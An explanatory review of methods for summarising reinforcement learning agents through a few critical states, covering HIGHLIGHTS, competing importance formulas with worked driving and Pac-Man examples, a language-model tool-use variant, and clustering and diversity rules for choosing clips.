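# Summarising a reinforcement learning agent through a few critical states: methods, evidence and limits

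## Policies, action values and the problem of summarising an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many attempts, comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. No programmer specifies the resulting behaviour. People who have to choose the agent, supervise it or ride in a vehicle it controls want to know how it behaves, but they cannot watch it in every situation it might meet. Since 2018, several research groups have offered summaries in which an algorithm picks out a few situations, usually ones where the choice of action matters a great deal, and shows people what the agent does there.

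Following how the picking works takes a small vocabulary, and a car on a motorway is enough to explain it.

### A car on a motorway

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway. When no other vehicle is nearby, it makes no real difference whether the car holds its speed or slightly slows down or speeds up. But if the vehicle directly in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once.

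Say that the car's software makes one decision a second. The *state* is the environment's description of the current situation, which includes the car's speed and lane and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. The *action* is what the car does next, limited in this example to braking, holding its speed or accelerating. A second later there is a new state and a *reward*, a number set by the designer's rule. Here the rule gives 1 point for every second without a crash and −100 for a crash, which ends the episode (one complete run). A sequence of consecutive states and the actions taken in them is a *trajectory*, and a short trajectory shown as video is a clip.

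A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people often simplify it by assuming the agent's observations reveal the full state of the environment. This assumption fails when a lorry hides a motorcycle from the car's cameras.

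An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The rule may give a single action or a probability for each action, written π(a|s) for action a in state s.

Reward arrives second by second, but the agent's aim is the *return*, the total from some moment onwards. Most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

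With γ = 0.9, a point received ten seconds from now counts for about 0.35. A car that never crashes collects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is usually defined as the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a car that gets through the present second has a clear road from then on. On an empty road, all three actions are then worth 10. If the vehicle ahead is braking hard, braking is still worth 10. Holding speed, if it ends in a crash half the time, is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and accelerating into a certain crash is worth −100.

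| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road: action value | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Empty road: policy's probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard: action value | 10 | −45 | −100 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard: policy's probability | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. In the emergency, it is 8.35. The −100 in the table is the value of an action that this policy takes one time in a hundred. Every action in every state has a value, even if the agent will almost never try it, and some measures of how much a state matters depend on the values of these rarely tried actions.

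*Policy entropy* comes from the probabilities alone. It measures how evenly the policy spreads them over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

On the empty road the entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three actions. In the emergency it is 0.16 bits. Low entropy means that the policy strongly favours one action, but that action may be wrong. In the same emergency, a policy that accelerated with probability 0.98 and took each of the other two actions with probability 0.01 would also have an entropy of 0.16 bits, and it would crash the car.

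Huang and colleagues' printed equation for the action value assumes that the agent takes the highest-valued action at every later step, whereas the standard definition assumes that the agent follows its policy. The two agree if the policy always picks the highest-valued action.

### Why nobody can read the policy off the agent

An agent has to estimate its action values from experience. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, each step of experience nudges one estimate:

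Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the car's estimate for braking in the emergency is 4. It brakes, receives 1 point, and reaches a clear road where it values the best action at 10. The new value for braking would be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 4 to 4.6. The estimates may be good after a great many such steps, but early on they can be badly wrong, and any summary that relies on them will then be wrong too.

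For a toy problem, the estimates fit in a table that a person could read. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Saulières gives two well-known examples. The Deep Q-Network approximates the action values with a network, while A3C learns a policy and a value function together. Huang and colleagues describe such a policy as mapping raw input, such as camera images, directly to probabilities over actions. Anyone with access to the network can print its weights, but they cannot tell from the weights whether a car it controls will stop for a cyclist.

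Feeding the network a state shows which action it chooses, but there are too many states to check them all. If ten quantities described the road and each had only ten levels, there would be ten billion states, and checking one per second would take about 317 years. A real vehicle has far more possible states. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, list speed, weather, road conditions, distances and data from cameras, lidar and radar among the components of an autonomous vehicle's state. They add that even a very experienced driver has probably never considered many of the possible combinations, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front.

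An overall score does not solve this problem, because an agent with an excellent average can still fail in particular situations. Huang and colleagues point out that a passenger who hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident still does not know which kinds of situation the car cannot handle.

### What people need the knowledge for

The literature describes three uses for these summaries. The first is choosing between agents that do the same job. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) uses search-and-rescue robots as its running example. After an earthquake, an operator may have several systems available, each of which explores a collapsed building differently, and little time to compare them.

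People also need to understand an agent to decide when to take over from it, as a passenger in a self-driving car or an engineer supervising robot arms might. If they trust the machine too little, they interfere when it is doing fine and lose the benefit of having it, and if they trust it too much, they leave it alone in situations it cannot handle. Appropriate trust means relying on the agent in states where it acts well and intervening in states where it does not, so a person who has become more trusting in every state has not acquired it. Knowing where the agent acts well also helps people decide how much autonomy to grant it in the first place.

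Another use of a summary is to find faults before they do harm. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined car whose policy treats stopping as critical in three situations: at a red light, at a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and at an empty crossing. One prospective passenger declines the ride because the third is plainly wrong. Another is willing to travel but notices that none of the three involves a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere on the road, and resolves to be ready for that. Learning from a state that the summary leaves out demands a lot of a viewer.

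A summary that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another. Amir and colleagues hypothesise that someone comparing two robots should see states where the robots act differently, while someone looking for blind spots needs to see states where a mistake would have serious consequences.

A summary shows examples of what an agent actually did across many situations, ideally before a person has to depend on it, and leaves the person to work out the rule behind them. Other kinds of explanation include saliency maps and readable substitute policies. A saliency map explains a single decision by highlighting the parts of an image that weighed most in the agent's choice. A readable substitute policy, such as a decision tree trained to imitate the network, gives the person an approximate rule.

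Fewer papers cover policy summaries than readable policies. In a survey of more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, Saulières counts 29 works on policy summaries of all kinds and 88 on readable policies, including 34 on readable substitutes for an opaque policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still describes explaining whole policies as a less mature area.

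### The problem, stated formally

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, turned the wish for a summary into a defined problem. Start with recordings of the agent at work. From them choose a set of k trajectories,

T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩,

each of which consists of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them:

⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩.

The number k is the viewer's budget, meaning the time and attention a person is prepared to give. This limit makes the problem hard, since without it one could show everything. In their experiments with agents playing the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir set k to 5 and l to 40, so a viewer saw 200 state-action pairs. A recording of 10,000 steps contains 9,961 possible clips of that length, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five of them if clips may overlap.

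Another way to set up the problem is to fix what the summary must achieve, such as covering the range of possible states, and look for the smallest set that achieves it. Amir and colleagues also mention this option, and state the problem for single state-action pairs instead of trajectories.

The case for trajectories is that one moment out of context may mean very little. Amir and Amir remark that watching a self-driving car for one second does not reveal much. A still picture of the motorway shows a gap of twenty metres to the next vehicle, but not whether the gap is closing. If a caption adds that the car is braking, the viewer still cannot tell whether it braked in time. A clip shows both, but the 200 states that make up five clips could instead have been 200 separate situations. Saulières lists thirteen works that present sequences and eight that present critical states. Video suits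 a robot or a game character, while an agent that gives investment advice would need charts or some other display.

Amir and Amir give two reasons why watching an agent works badly as an alternative to summarising it. Much of what an agent does is uninteresting (their example is a car stuck in traffic for an hour), and people who face a long recording give up or stop paying attention, perhaps just before the part that matters.

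Amir and Amir also tested their selection algorithm on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which reached average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online saw clips of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct choice. Some of the clips were chosen by the algorithm. Others were the first five stretches of play, which is what a person would see by watching from the start until time ran out. The odds of picking the better agent were about twelve times as high with the selected clips (an odds ratio of 12.09). An increase of that size would take someone from being right half the time to being right 92 per cent of the time.

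The opening clips misled participants most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Participants often described the strongest agent as a risky player. Amir and Amir guess that it took more chances early in the game, and that people who saw only the opening rated it lower for this. The size of the effect is specific to this game and its opening. More generally, the start of an episode is a biased sample of what an agent does, and watching attentively does not correct for that.

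The formal statement specifies the size of a summary but not which of the 8 × 10¹⁷ candidates is good. A film of a car cruising down a clear highway could be the right size, yet it wouldn't show what the car does when another car cuts in or a person steps into the road. Amir and Amir suggest three criteria for choosing states: how much a different action would change the outcome, how varied the chosen states are, and how often the agent will meet them. These criteria can conflict, since an emergency stop matters a great deal but rarely happens. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, is based on the first criterion, which they call the importance of a state.

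## What makes a state important

Quantifying Amir and Amir's notion of importance requires choosing which actions to compare. One can compare the best action with the worst, the average or the second-best, and the choice affects which moments a viewer sees.

### The formulas

HIGHLIGHTS takes the difference between the highest and the lowest action value:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, trace this formula to Clouse's thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). Clouse used it to estimate how confident a learner was in a state. In Torrey and Taylor's work, a trained agent could advise a beginner only a fixed number of times, so it saved its advice for states whose importance reached a threshold. They computed importance from the teacher's fully learned values, not the beginner's. A beginner's estimates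 are almost the same for every action, so a small difference between them may only reflect a lack of training, whereas in a well-trained agent it means that the choice matters little. HIGHLIGHTS uses the values of whichever agent it summarises, however much training that agent has had.

Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average of all the actions, whose number is |A|:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

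Under one definition, a state is critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting optimally. Acting at random means choosing each action with equal probability, including actions the agent would never take.

A stricter comparison sets the best action against the second best, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does for agents that play Pac-Man:

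I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from the variance of the return. The return from a state varies partly because the agent might choose different actions and partly because of chance after it has chosen. Subtracting the part due to chance leaves the variance of the action values:

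I(s) = Var(G | s) − Eₐ[Var(G | s, a)] = Varₐ[Q(s, a)]

Karino and colleagues also give every action the same probability in this calculation.

Huang and colleagues offer another definition that needs no action values at all. It makes a state critical if the policy entropy there is below a threshold t:

H(s) < t

This definition assumes that the policy strongly prefers one action only where the choice matters. Whether that is true depends on how the agent was trained.

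### Three states that the formulas rank differently

Suppose a small vehicle has three possible actions. On an open road, all three are fine. At a cliff edge, two keep it on the track and the third sends it off the cliff. In a narrow gap, one action gets it through and the other two drive it into a wall.

To work out an entropy we also need a policy. A softmax policy turns action values into probabilities, with a temperature τ that controls how strongly it favours the better actions:

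π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The entropies in the table are for τ = 1.

| | Open road | Cliff edge | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 8, 7.9, −12 | 8, −4, −4 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.2 | 20 | 12 |
| Highest minus average | 0.1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Highest minus second-highest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Variance, equal probabilities | 0.007 | 88.4 | 32 |
| Policy entropy (bits) | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

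The highest-minus-lowest and variance measures rank the cliff edge as the most critical state, while the highest-minus-average, highest-minus-second-highest and entropy measures rank the narrow gap first. The highest-minus-second-highest measure also ranks the cliff edge no higher than the open road.

These rankings are all valid because the formulas measure different things. Highest minus lowest gives the loss from the worst possible move, which a passenger needs to know when deciding where to watch the vehicle closely. Highest minus average gives the expected loss from choosing an action at random. The narrow gap ranks above the cliff edge on this measure because two of its three actions are bad, compared with one of three at the cliff edge. The variance also reflects random choice, but it squares the differences, so one terrible action can outweigh two bad ones. Highest minus second-highest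 gives the loss from the smallest possible error. It suits someone who wants to know whether the agent has learned the one manoeuvre that works, but it misses every state where two actions are about equally good and the rest are fatal, such as when a car can pass an obstacle on either side.

The entropy measures how firm the agent's preference is, and it depends heavily on the temperature. With τ = 10, the cliff edge has an entropy of 1.28 bits and the narrow gap 1.33, so the cliff edge becomes the more critical of the two, even though the action values have not changed. At a low temperature, the policy almost never takes an action that is clearly worse than the best, so the entropy stays high only where the best actions are nearly tied. At a high temperature, it takes bad actions fairly often, and the ranking comes closer to the ranking by variance.

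A 2022 survey of explainable reinforcement learning by Milani, Topin and colleagues describes another variant, used in VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a network. VIPER concentrates on states where the value of the state is far above the lowest action value, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). For a competent agent, this is nearly the same as the highest action value minus the lowest (19.95 against 20 at the cliff edge, with the softmax policy at τ = 1). But if an agent drives over the cliff 98 per cent of the time and takes each of the safe actions 1 per cent of the time, the value of the state is −11.6 and the VIPER measure drops to 0.4. The state where the agent nearly always drives over the cliff would then score almost as low as the open road. That may not matter much for imitating a good policy, but it would be a serious flaw in a summary meant to expose a bad one.

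### Why Huang's team rewarded randomness

Most reinforcement learning agents are trained only to get a high return. Such an agent may learn to always take the action worth 10 on the open road, although the action worth 9.9 is practically as good. Its policy's entropy is then zero both on the open road and in the narrow gap, so a threshold on entropy marks every state as critical.

Huang and colleagues avoided this by training their policies with soft actor-critic, a method that adds a bonus for entropy to the reward at every step. The agent maximises the expected value of

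Σ γᵗ [rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ))]

where α sets how much the entropy counts against the reward. Such an agent gains by varying its actions where the choice costs little, and it gives up the bonus where varying them would cost a lot. For a single decision with fixed action values, the best compromise is the softmax policy with τ = α, provided the entropy uses natural logarithms. So α does the work of the temperature in the three-state example, and someone who trains with a different α can get a different list of critical states.

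Soft actor-critic learns action values alongside the policy, so Huang and colleagues could try both definitions on the same agents. They found the one based on action values more reliable, because the policy may learn to exploit quirks of the environment, such as action clipping, to raise its entropy. Suppose that a simulator accepts steering commands between −1 and 1 and treats anything larger as 1. In an emergency that requires the sharpest possible turn, the policy can spread its commands evenly between 1 and 5. All of these commands turn the wheel equally far, but their entropy is high, so the entropy test would not count the state as critical. The action values would still mark it as critical, because steering hard would be worth far more than going straight.

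This observation comes from practice with one training method. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the two definitions disagreed.

### Where the formulas go wrong

Amir and Amir admit that highest minus lowest may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent will never consider the worst of them. Nearly every stretch of real road offers some disastrous action, such as driving off a bridge. If the open road had this as a fourth action, with a value of −100, highest minus lowest would jump from 0.2 to 110 and highest minus average from 0.1 to 27.6, while highest minus second-highest would stay at 0.1.

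Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a similar case, a car on a straight, empty road. The situation doesn't seem critical, but a driver who suddenly wrenches the wheel may hit a wall. They expect the variance of the action values to be low there because most actions do no harm, but the variance also depends on how bad the crash is. If 199 of 200 steering settings are worth 10 and the other is worth −100, the highest value is only 0.55 above the average, but the variance is 60, nearly twice the variance in the narrow gap example.

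They propose weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it, which they think may come closer to what people regard as critical. This removes the influence of the wrenched wheel. But a good agent rarely takes bad actions anywhere, so the weighting also discounts them at the cliff edge and in the narrow gap. With the softmax policy at τ = 1, the weighted variance is 0.0066 on the open road, 0.0025 at the cliff edge and 0.0018 in the narrow gap, so the open road ranks first. For choosing clips to show people, this seems a worse problem than the one the weighting solves.

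Formulas that use an average or second-best value are harder to apply to continuous actions, because they need a list of actions to compare. Huang and colleagues divided the steering range in their driving simulator into 200 evenly spaced settings, and Karino and colleagues drew 1,000 random actions for a simulated walking robot. With either method, the result depends on the range of permitted actions, because a wider range includes more useless actions, which lower the average.

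The difference between the highest and second-highest action values does not work as a measure of importance when actions are continuous. In a narrow gap, for example, steering straight might be worth 8, with the value falling along a smooth curve to −4 at 0.1 to either side and staying there out to the steering limits of −1 and 1. If neighbouring settings are 0.01 apart, the second-best one is worth 7.88, so the state's importance is only 0.12, and a finer grid would make it smaller still. The highest value minus the average is about 11.2, which reflects much better how much the choice of steering matters here.

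All of this assumes the action values are known, but the agent only has estimates, which are likely to be worst for actions it has rarely tried. Suppose the vehicle has never gone over the cliff, and its estimate for doing so is still the starting value of 0. The difference between the highest and lowest values at the cliff edge is then 8 instead of 20, and the narrow gap ranks above it. The error can also go the other way. Torrey and Taylor started their agents with pessimistic values, which experience then adjusted upwards. If the values are in a simple table, an action that the agent never tries keeps its low starting value, so a state can look important just because the agent hasn't explored it.

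The difference between the highest and lowest action values is especially sensitive to estimation errors because it always includes the most extreme estimate. The difference between the highest and second-highest uses the two actions that a trained agent has probably tried most. Amir and Amir suspect that inaccurate values made the summaries of their less-trained agents less useful, and they suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Spielberg and Azaria also let a person set the importance score. In Pong, for example, a person can set it to 0 when the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle and to 1 when it is approaching. One can also measure importance by making the agent take different actions and recording the return, which requires no value estimates but a great many runs.

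Even with accurate values, a difference of 5 can be large for one agent and trivial for another. Torrey and Taylor note that each of their teachers had its own range of importance. In their Mountain Car task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the reward is −1 for every step until it reaches the top. In Pac-Man, eating a food pellet earns 10 points and eating a ghost earns 200. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it multiplies every difference between action values by ten and every variance by a hundred. If the threshold for a critical state is a difference of 1 between the highest and lowest action values, this change makes the open road critical when it wasn't before.

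Huang and colleagues avoided a fixed threshold by recording 10,000 steps of each policy and keeping the states with the top 10 per cent of scores. Karino and colleagues used the same percentage. The scale of the scores then doesn't matter, but a state is critical only relative to the others in the recording. If a car spends all 10,000 steps on an empty road, the method still labels 1,000 states critical.

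A difference in preferences is a better reason than a difference in scale for two agents to disagree about how important a state is. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* includes one Pac-Man agent that most prefers eating blue ghosts (which Pac-Man can eat after swallowing a power pill) and another that most prefers eating power pills. When a blue ghost is in the next square, the choice of move matters much more for the first agent. Importance can also depend on skill. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a chance to shoot a three-pointer, which is more critical for a professional basketball player than for a novice, who will probably miss.

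Every formula built on action values measures how much expected return an agent loses by taking one wrong step and then behaving as usual. Many wrong steps are easy to correct, so this loss can be small even in a dangerous situation. For example, a car that makes ten decisions a second loses very little by braking one decision late. Each decision can therefore have low importance, even though the ten together determine whether the car crashes.

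*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows a related oddity in a small version of Pac-Man. In the scenarios where the aim is to eat, the highest-minus-lowest measure selected states in which Pac-Man was right next to the food. The difference between eating the food and turning away from it is large in these states, but one would not expect Pac-Man to need guidance there.

Discounting alone can make importance rise as Pac-Man gets closer to a pellet and the right move becomes more obvious. If the pellet is worth 10 and γ = 0.9, moving towards it from one step away is worth 10. Turning away adds two steps and is worth 8.1, a difference of 1.9. From five steps away, the two moves are worth 6.56 and 5.31, a difference of 1.25.

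The objection is stronger if the summary is meant to teach someone to play than if it is meant to check the agent. Someone checking the agent would have learned a lot about it if it had turned away from the pill.

### Frequency, surprise and danger

A state that the agent visits often is not necessarily important. Earlier research looked for bottlenecks, often defined as states that an agent visits frequently on its way from one region to another. Karino and colleagues point out that a bottleneck need not be critical, since an agent that takes a wrong turn there may be able to retrace its steps. For example, a doorway between two rooms is a bottleneck because every route goes through it, but an agent that misses it loses only a couple of steps.

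Karino and colleagues tested their method in a maze of 121 cells. Cliffs fill the middle column except for one cell at the centre, the goal is on the far side, and falling off a cliff ends the episode with a reward of −1. The central cell had the highest variance of action values. They then made a learning agent choose the action with the highest estimated value 95 per cent of the time in critical states, and explore more elsewhere. It needed a median of 6,450 steps to find the shortest path, compared with 22,815 for an agent that explored equally in all states. At least in this maze, then, the variance of action values identifies states that make a difference to learning, but this doesn't show that the same states are the best ones to show a person.

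Surprise also differs from importance. In Q-learning, the bracketed term in the update rule, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), is the difference between what the agent expected and what it now estimates. This error can be large even where the choice of action didn't matter, as when a gust of wind slows a car whatever the driver does. An agent that steers through the same narrow gap every day will find nothing surprising there, but its choice of action still matters as much.

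A state's importance is different from its danger, though the two are probably easy to confuse. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) offers a convenient way to separate them. It splits each action value into the value of the state, V(s), and the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy can expect on average in that state. Subtracting 100 from every action value in a state makes the state much worse but changes neither the advantages nor the result of any of the importance formulas.

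If a crash has become unavoidable and all three actions are worth −90, the importance is zero. Such states occur in Huang and colleagues' driving simulator, where the agent can steer but cannot brake, and slower cars sometimes leave it no way through. Someone who wants to know how the car got into an unavoidable crash has to look at earlier states, where its choice of action still mattered. Importance also disappears when success is certain whatever the agent does. In the game Breakout, where a player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air, Karino and colleagues found that the states just before the paddle reached the ball's path were critical, but that states were no longer critical once the paddle was sure to meet the ball.

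### Critical states for agents that use tools

Large language models can also work as agents. An action is a whole message or a call to a tool, such as a function that looks up a file, and the state is everything in the conversation so far. Because the exact same conversation hardly ever occurs twice, *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) redefines a critical state as a class of contexts. The definition is meant for deciding which of an agent's responses to train, not for summarising the agent.

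An example of such a class is "the user has asked for something that requires a tool which is not available yet". Every response in the class receives a local score z, which has to be available within a few turns. Write Q(x, a) for the expected local score of response a in context x. The class is a critical state for a particular model if three conditions hold in every context that remains after filtering:

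- Once the context and the score are known, the action carries no further information about the final return (action-sufficiency).
- The best action's expected score beats the average of a reference policy by a set margin: maxₐ Q(x, a) − E[Q(x, a)] ≥ Δ, with actions drawn from the reference policy (headroom).
- The expected score differs between the actions that the model itself produces: Varₐ[Q(x, a)] > 0, with actions drawn from the model (trainability).

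The third condition uses the same variance as Karino and colleagues, but weights actions by the model's own probabilities instead of equally. In the narrow gap discussed earlier, the softmax policy at τ = 1 gives a variance of 0.0018, and the best action beats the policy's average by only about 0.00015, so any sensible margin would exclude the gap. An agent has nothing left to learn in a situation it has mastered, so Chen and colleagues have no reason to train it there. But a person deciding whether to trust the agent would want to see it handle that situation. The two literatures therefore use the same term for sets of states that can have little in common.

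Chen and colleagues needed the third condition because a varying score does not prove that the action matters. In one pilot, the model's response was a clean refusal in every run they kept from one group, yet the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. They also give an example with four equally likely actions. If the actions succeed with probabilities 0, 0, 1 and 1, the variance due to the action is 1/4, and if the probabilities are 0, ½, ½ and 1, it is 1/8. The overall success rate is one half in both cases, so someone who records only successes and failures cannot tell them apart.

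Chen and colleagues separate the effect of an action from later luck by freezing the conversation at one point, sampling several responses and continuing the conversation several times from each. In their main study they used eight responses with four continuations each. The variance between the eight average outcomes still contains some luck, so they subtract the average variance within a response, divided by the number of continuations per response. If the variance between averages were 0.08 and the average variance within a response were 0.20, the estimate would be 0.08 − 0.20/4 = 0.03.

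Chen and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-4-26B, a language model, on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In some tasks, a necessary tool is missing until the next turn. In others, the user leaves out necessary information and supplies it in the next turn. The researchers could train either the model's response before the missing item arrives or its response afterwards.

| Missing item and trained response | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before and after training |
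|---|---|---|
| Tool, response afterwards | 0.0267 | 0.14 → 0.283 |
| Tool, response before | 0.0103 | 0.14 → 0.095 |
| Information, response before | 0.0361 | 0.435 → 0.473 |
| Information, response afterwards | 0.0000 | 0.435 → 0.445 |

In both kinds of task, training the response with the higher variance worked better. The result for the missing tool is fairly convincing, since the gain of 14 percentage points is an average over four training runs that differed little. The gain for the missing information is 3.8 points, which Chen and colleagues call only directional. The responses with lower variance each had a single training run. The experiment supports the method's choice of response, but two pairs are too few to show whether the size of the variance predicts the size of the gain. The choice also does not carry over from model to model, since Chen and colleagues trained a different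 response for Nemotron, the one before the tool arrives.

A practical advantage of a class of contexts over a single state is that people can name it. An engineer understands "memory is full" but not a list of numbers describing one moment. However, someone has to decide what belongs in the class. Chen and colleagues proposed the missing-tool class themselves after comparing the model's failures with those of a stronger model. For full memory, a flag in the data marks the cases.

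The right action can also differ between states in the same class. When the memory is full, the agent has to delete an entry that is safe to lose, and that may be a different entry each time. Seeing what the agent does in one state is enough to understand that state but not the whole class, because a viewer who has watched it delete the right entry once still doesn't know how it picks the next one.

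## Choosing a short set of clips: importance, variety and contrast

An importance score ranks individual states, but the five highest-scoring states in a recording may be five consecutive moments of one emergency. A summary algorithm therefore also needs rules for where each clip starts and stops and how different the clips must be.

### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and builds the summary as it goes, without storing the whole recording. It keeps a running list of the last l states and actions, and a priority queue with room for k clips. (A priority queue is a list that always gives up its lowest-scoring entry first.) At each step of the simulation, the algorithm works as follows:

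1. The agent acts. The algorithm adds the state and the action to the running list and, if the list is full, deletes the oldest entry.
2. It computes the state's importance from the agent's own action values.
3. It admits the state to the queue if there is still room, or if the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip there, which then drops out.
4. A set number of steps after admitting a state, it copies the running list into the queue as that state's clip.
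5. It admits no other state until a minimum gap has passed, so that clips do not overlap.

For their Ms. Pac-Man agents, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states, with a gap of 50 states. Each clip has 29 states before the key state and ten after it, so a viewer mostly sees how Pac-Man got into the situation.

Because HIGHLIGHTS decides on each state as it occurs, it can admit a state too early. Suppose the lowest score in the queue is 8, and a ghost closing in on Pac-Man raises the importance from 9 to 14 to 20 over three steps. The algorithm admits the first state, and the gap rule makes it skip the other two. The clip still shows the whole chase, but its score is 9, so a state from elsewhere with a score of 12 can replace it. A version that worked on a finished recording could look for the peak. Amir and Amir think this version would be easy to write, but they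 preferred the one that runs during the game because it needs less time and memory and could run while the agent trains.

The printed pseudocode also does not clear the running list between games. If a game ends four steps after the key state, the last six steps of the clip come from a new game, which could confuse anyone trying to see how the agent died.

### Filling up with near-duplicates

The gap rule keeps clips apart in time, but the same kind of situation can come up repeatedly. In the example below, five candidate states arrive in the order shown, and the summary has room for three clips.

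| Candidate | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS keeps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a ghost | 60 | escape 60 | escape 60 |
| Power pill nearby | 30 | escape 60, pill 30 | escape 60, pill 30 |
| Blue ghost nearby | 40 | escape 60, pill 30, blue ghost 40 | escape 60, pill 30, blue ghost 40 |
| Escape from a ghost | 65 | escape 60, escape 65, blue ghost 40 | escape 65, pill 30, blue ghost 40 |
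| Escape from a ghost | 70 | escape 60, escape 65, escape 70 | escape 70, pill 30, blue ghost 40 |

HIGHLIGHTS selects three escapes, so the viewer never learns whether the agent can hunt. Amir and Amir designed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to prevent this by changing one rule. When the summary is full, a new state competes with the clip it most resembles instead of the lowest-scoring clip. The second and third escapes therefore replace earlier escapes, and the clips of the pill and the blue ghost stay in the summary despite their low scores.

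The new rule helps keep variety that is already in the summary but does little to add more. If the three escapes had come first, a power pill worth 30 would have been compared with the escape it most resembled and rejected. Even a pill worth 62 would be rejected if its nearest match were the escape worth 70, although plain HIGHLIGHTS would have admitted it in place of the escape worth 60. The contents of a summary can therefore depend on the order in which the agent encountered states. The variant still seems to be an improvement in practice, since people told the two weakest Pac-Man agents apart more often with it.

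Choosing a varied set of clips also requires a measure of how similar two states are. Amir and Amir suggest the Euclidean distance between lists of numbers that describe the states. For a car, the list might include speed in kilometres per hour and lane number. Unless someone rescales these numbers, a difference of three lanes counts the same as a difference of 3 km/h.

### One state from each cluster

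To get variety, Huang and colleagues take the most critical 10 per cent of their 10,000 recorded time steps, divide these 1,000 states into ten clusters and show what the policy does in the most critical state in each cluster.

K-means clustering starts with ten points as centres, assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. The version they used, k-means++, picks starting centres that tend to lie far apart.

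Huang and colleagues measure the distance between states using the agent's own neural network. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, and they compare the lists from the last hidden layer, just before the output. Two traffic situations count as similar if their lists are similar, even if the surrounding cars are in different places. This avoids the problem of units, but it groups states by how the network represents them, and a person might group them differently.

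With this method the order of events no longer matters, and a cluster of five states gets as much room as a cluster of 500. However, the method keeps only the most critical 10 per cent of states before it clusters them. If all 1,000 of those states are near-collisions with slow cars, the ten clusters will be ten varieties of near-collision, and a slightly less critical situation, such as drifting towards the edge of the road, cannot appear. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV has no such cut, so its summary can include a state of modest importance if no similar state scores higher.

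The number of clusters is also a guess. If the 1,000 states contain only four kinds of situation, ten clusters would show some kinds more than once. If they contain twenty, some kinds would share a cluster, and only the most critical kind in each cluster would appear.

### Selecting for frequency, certainty and value

A set of critical moments tells a viewer little about how an agent spends the rest of its time. Amir and Amir themselves warn that people may give a striking event too much weight if they cannot tell how often it happens. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select states on other grounds, which they call interestingness elements:

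- *Frequency* is the number of times the agent has visited a state. The most visited states show its routine, and the least visited may show situations it has barely explored.
- *Execution certainty* depends on how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the N actions in a state. The measure is −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N, which is entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an agent has taken each of four actions 25 times, the result is 1. If it has taken one action 97 times and the others once each, the result is 0.12.
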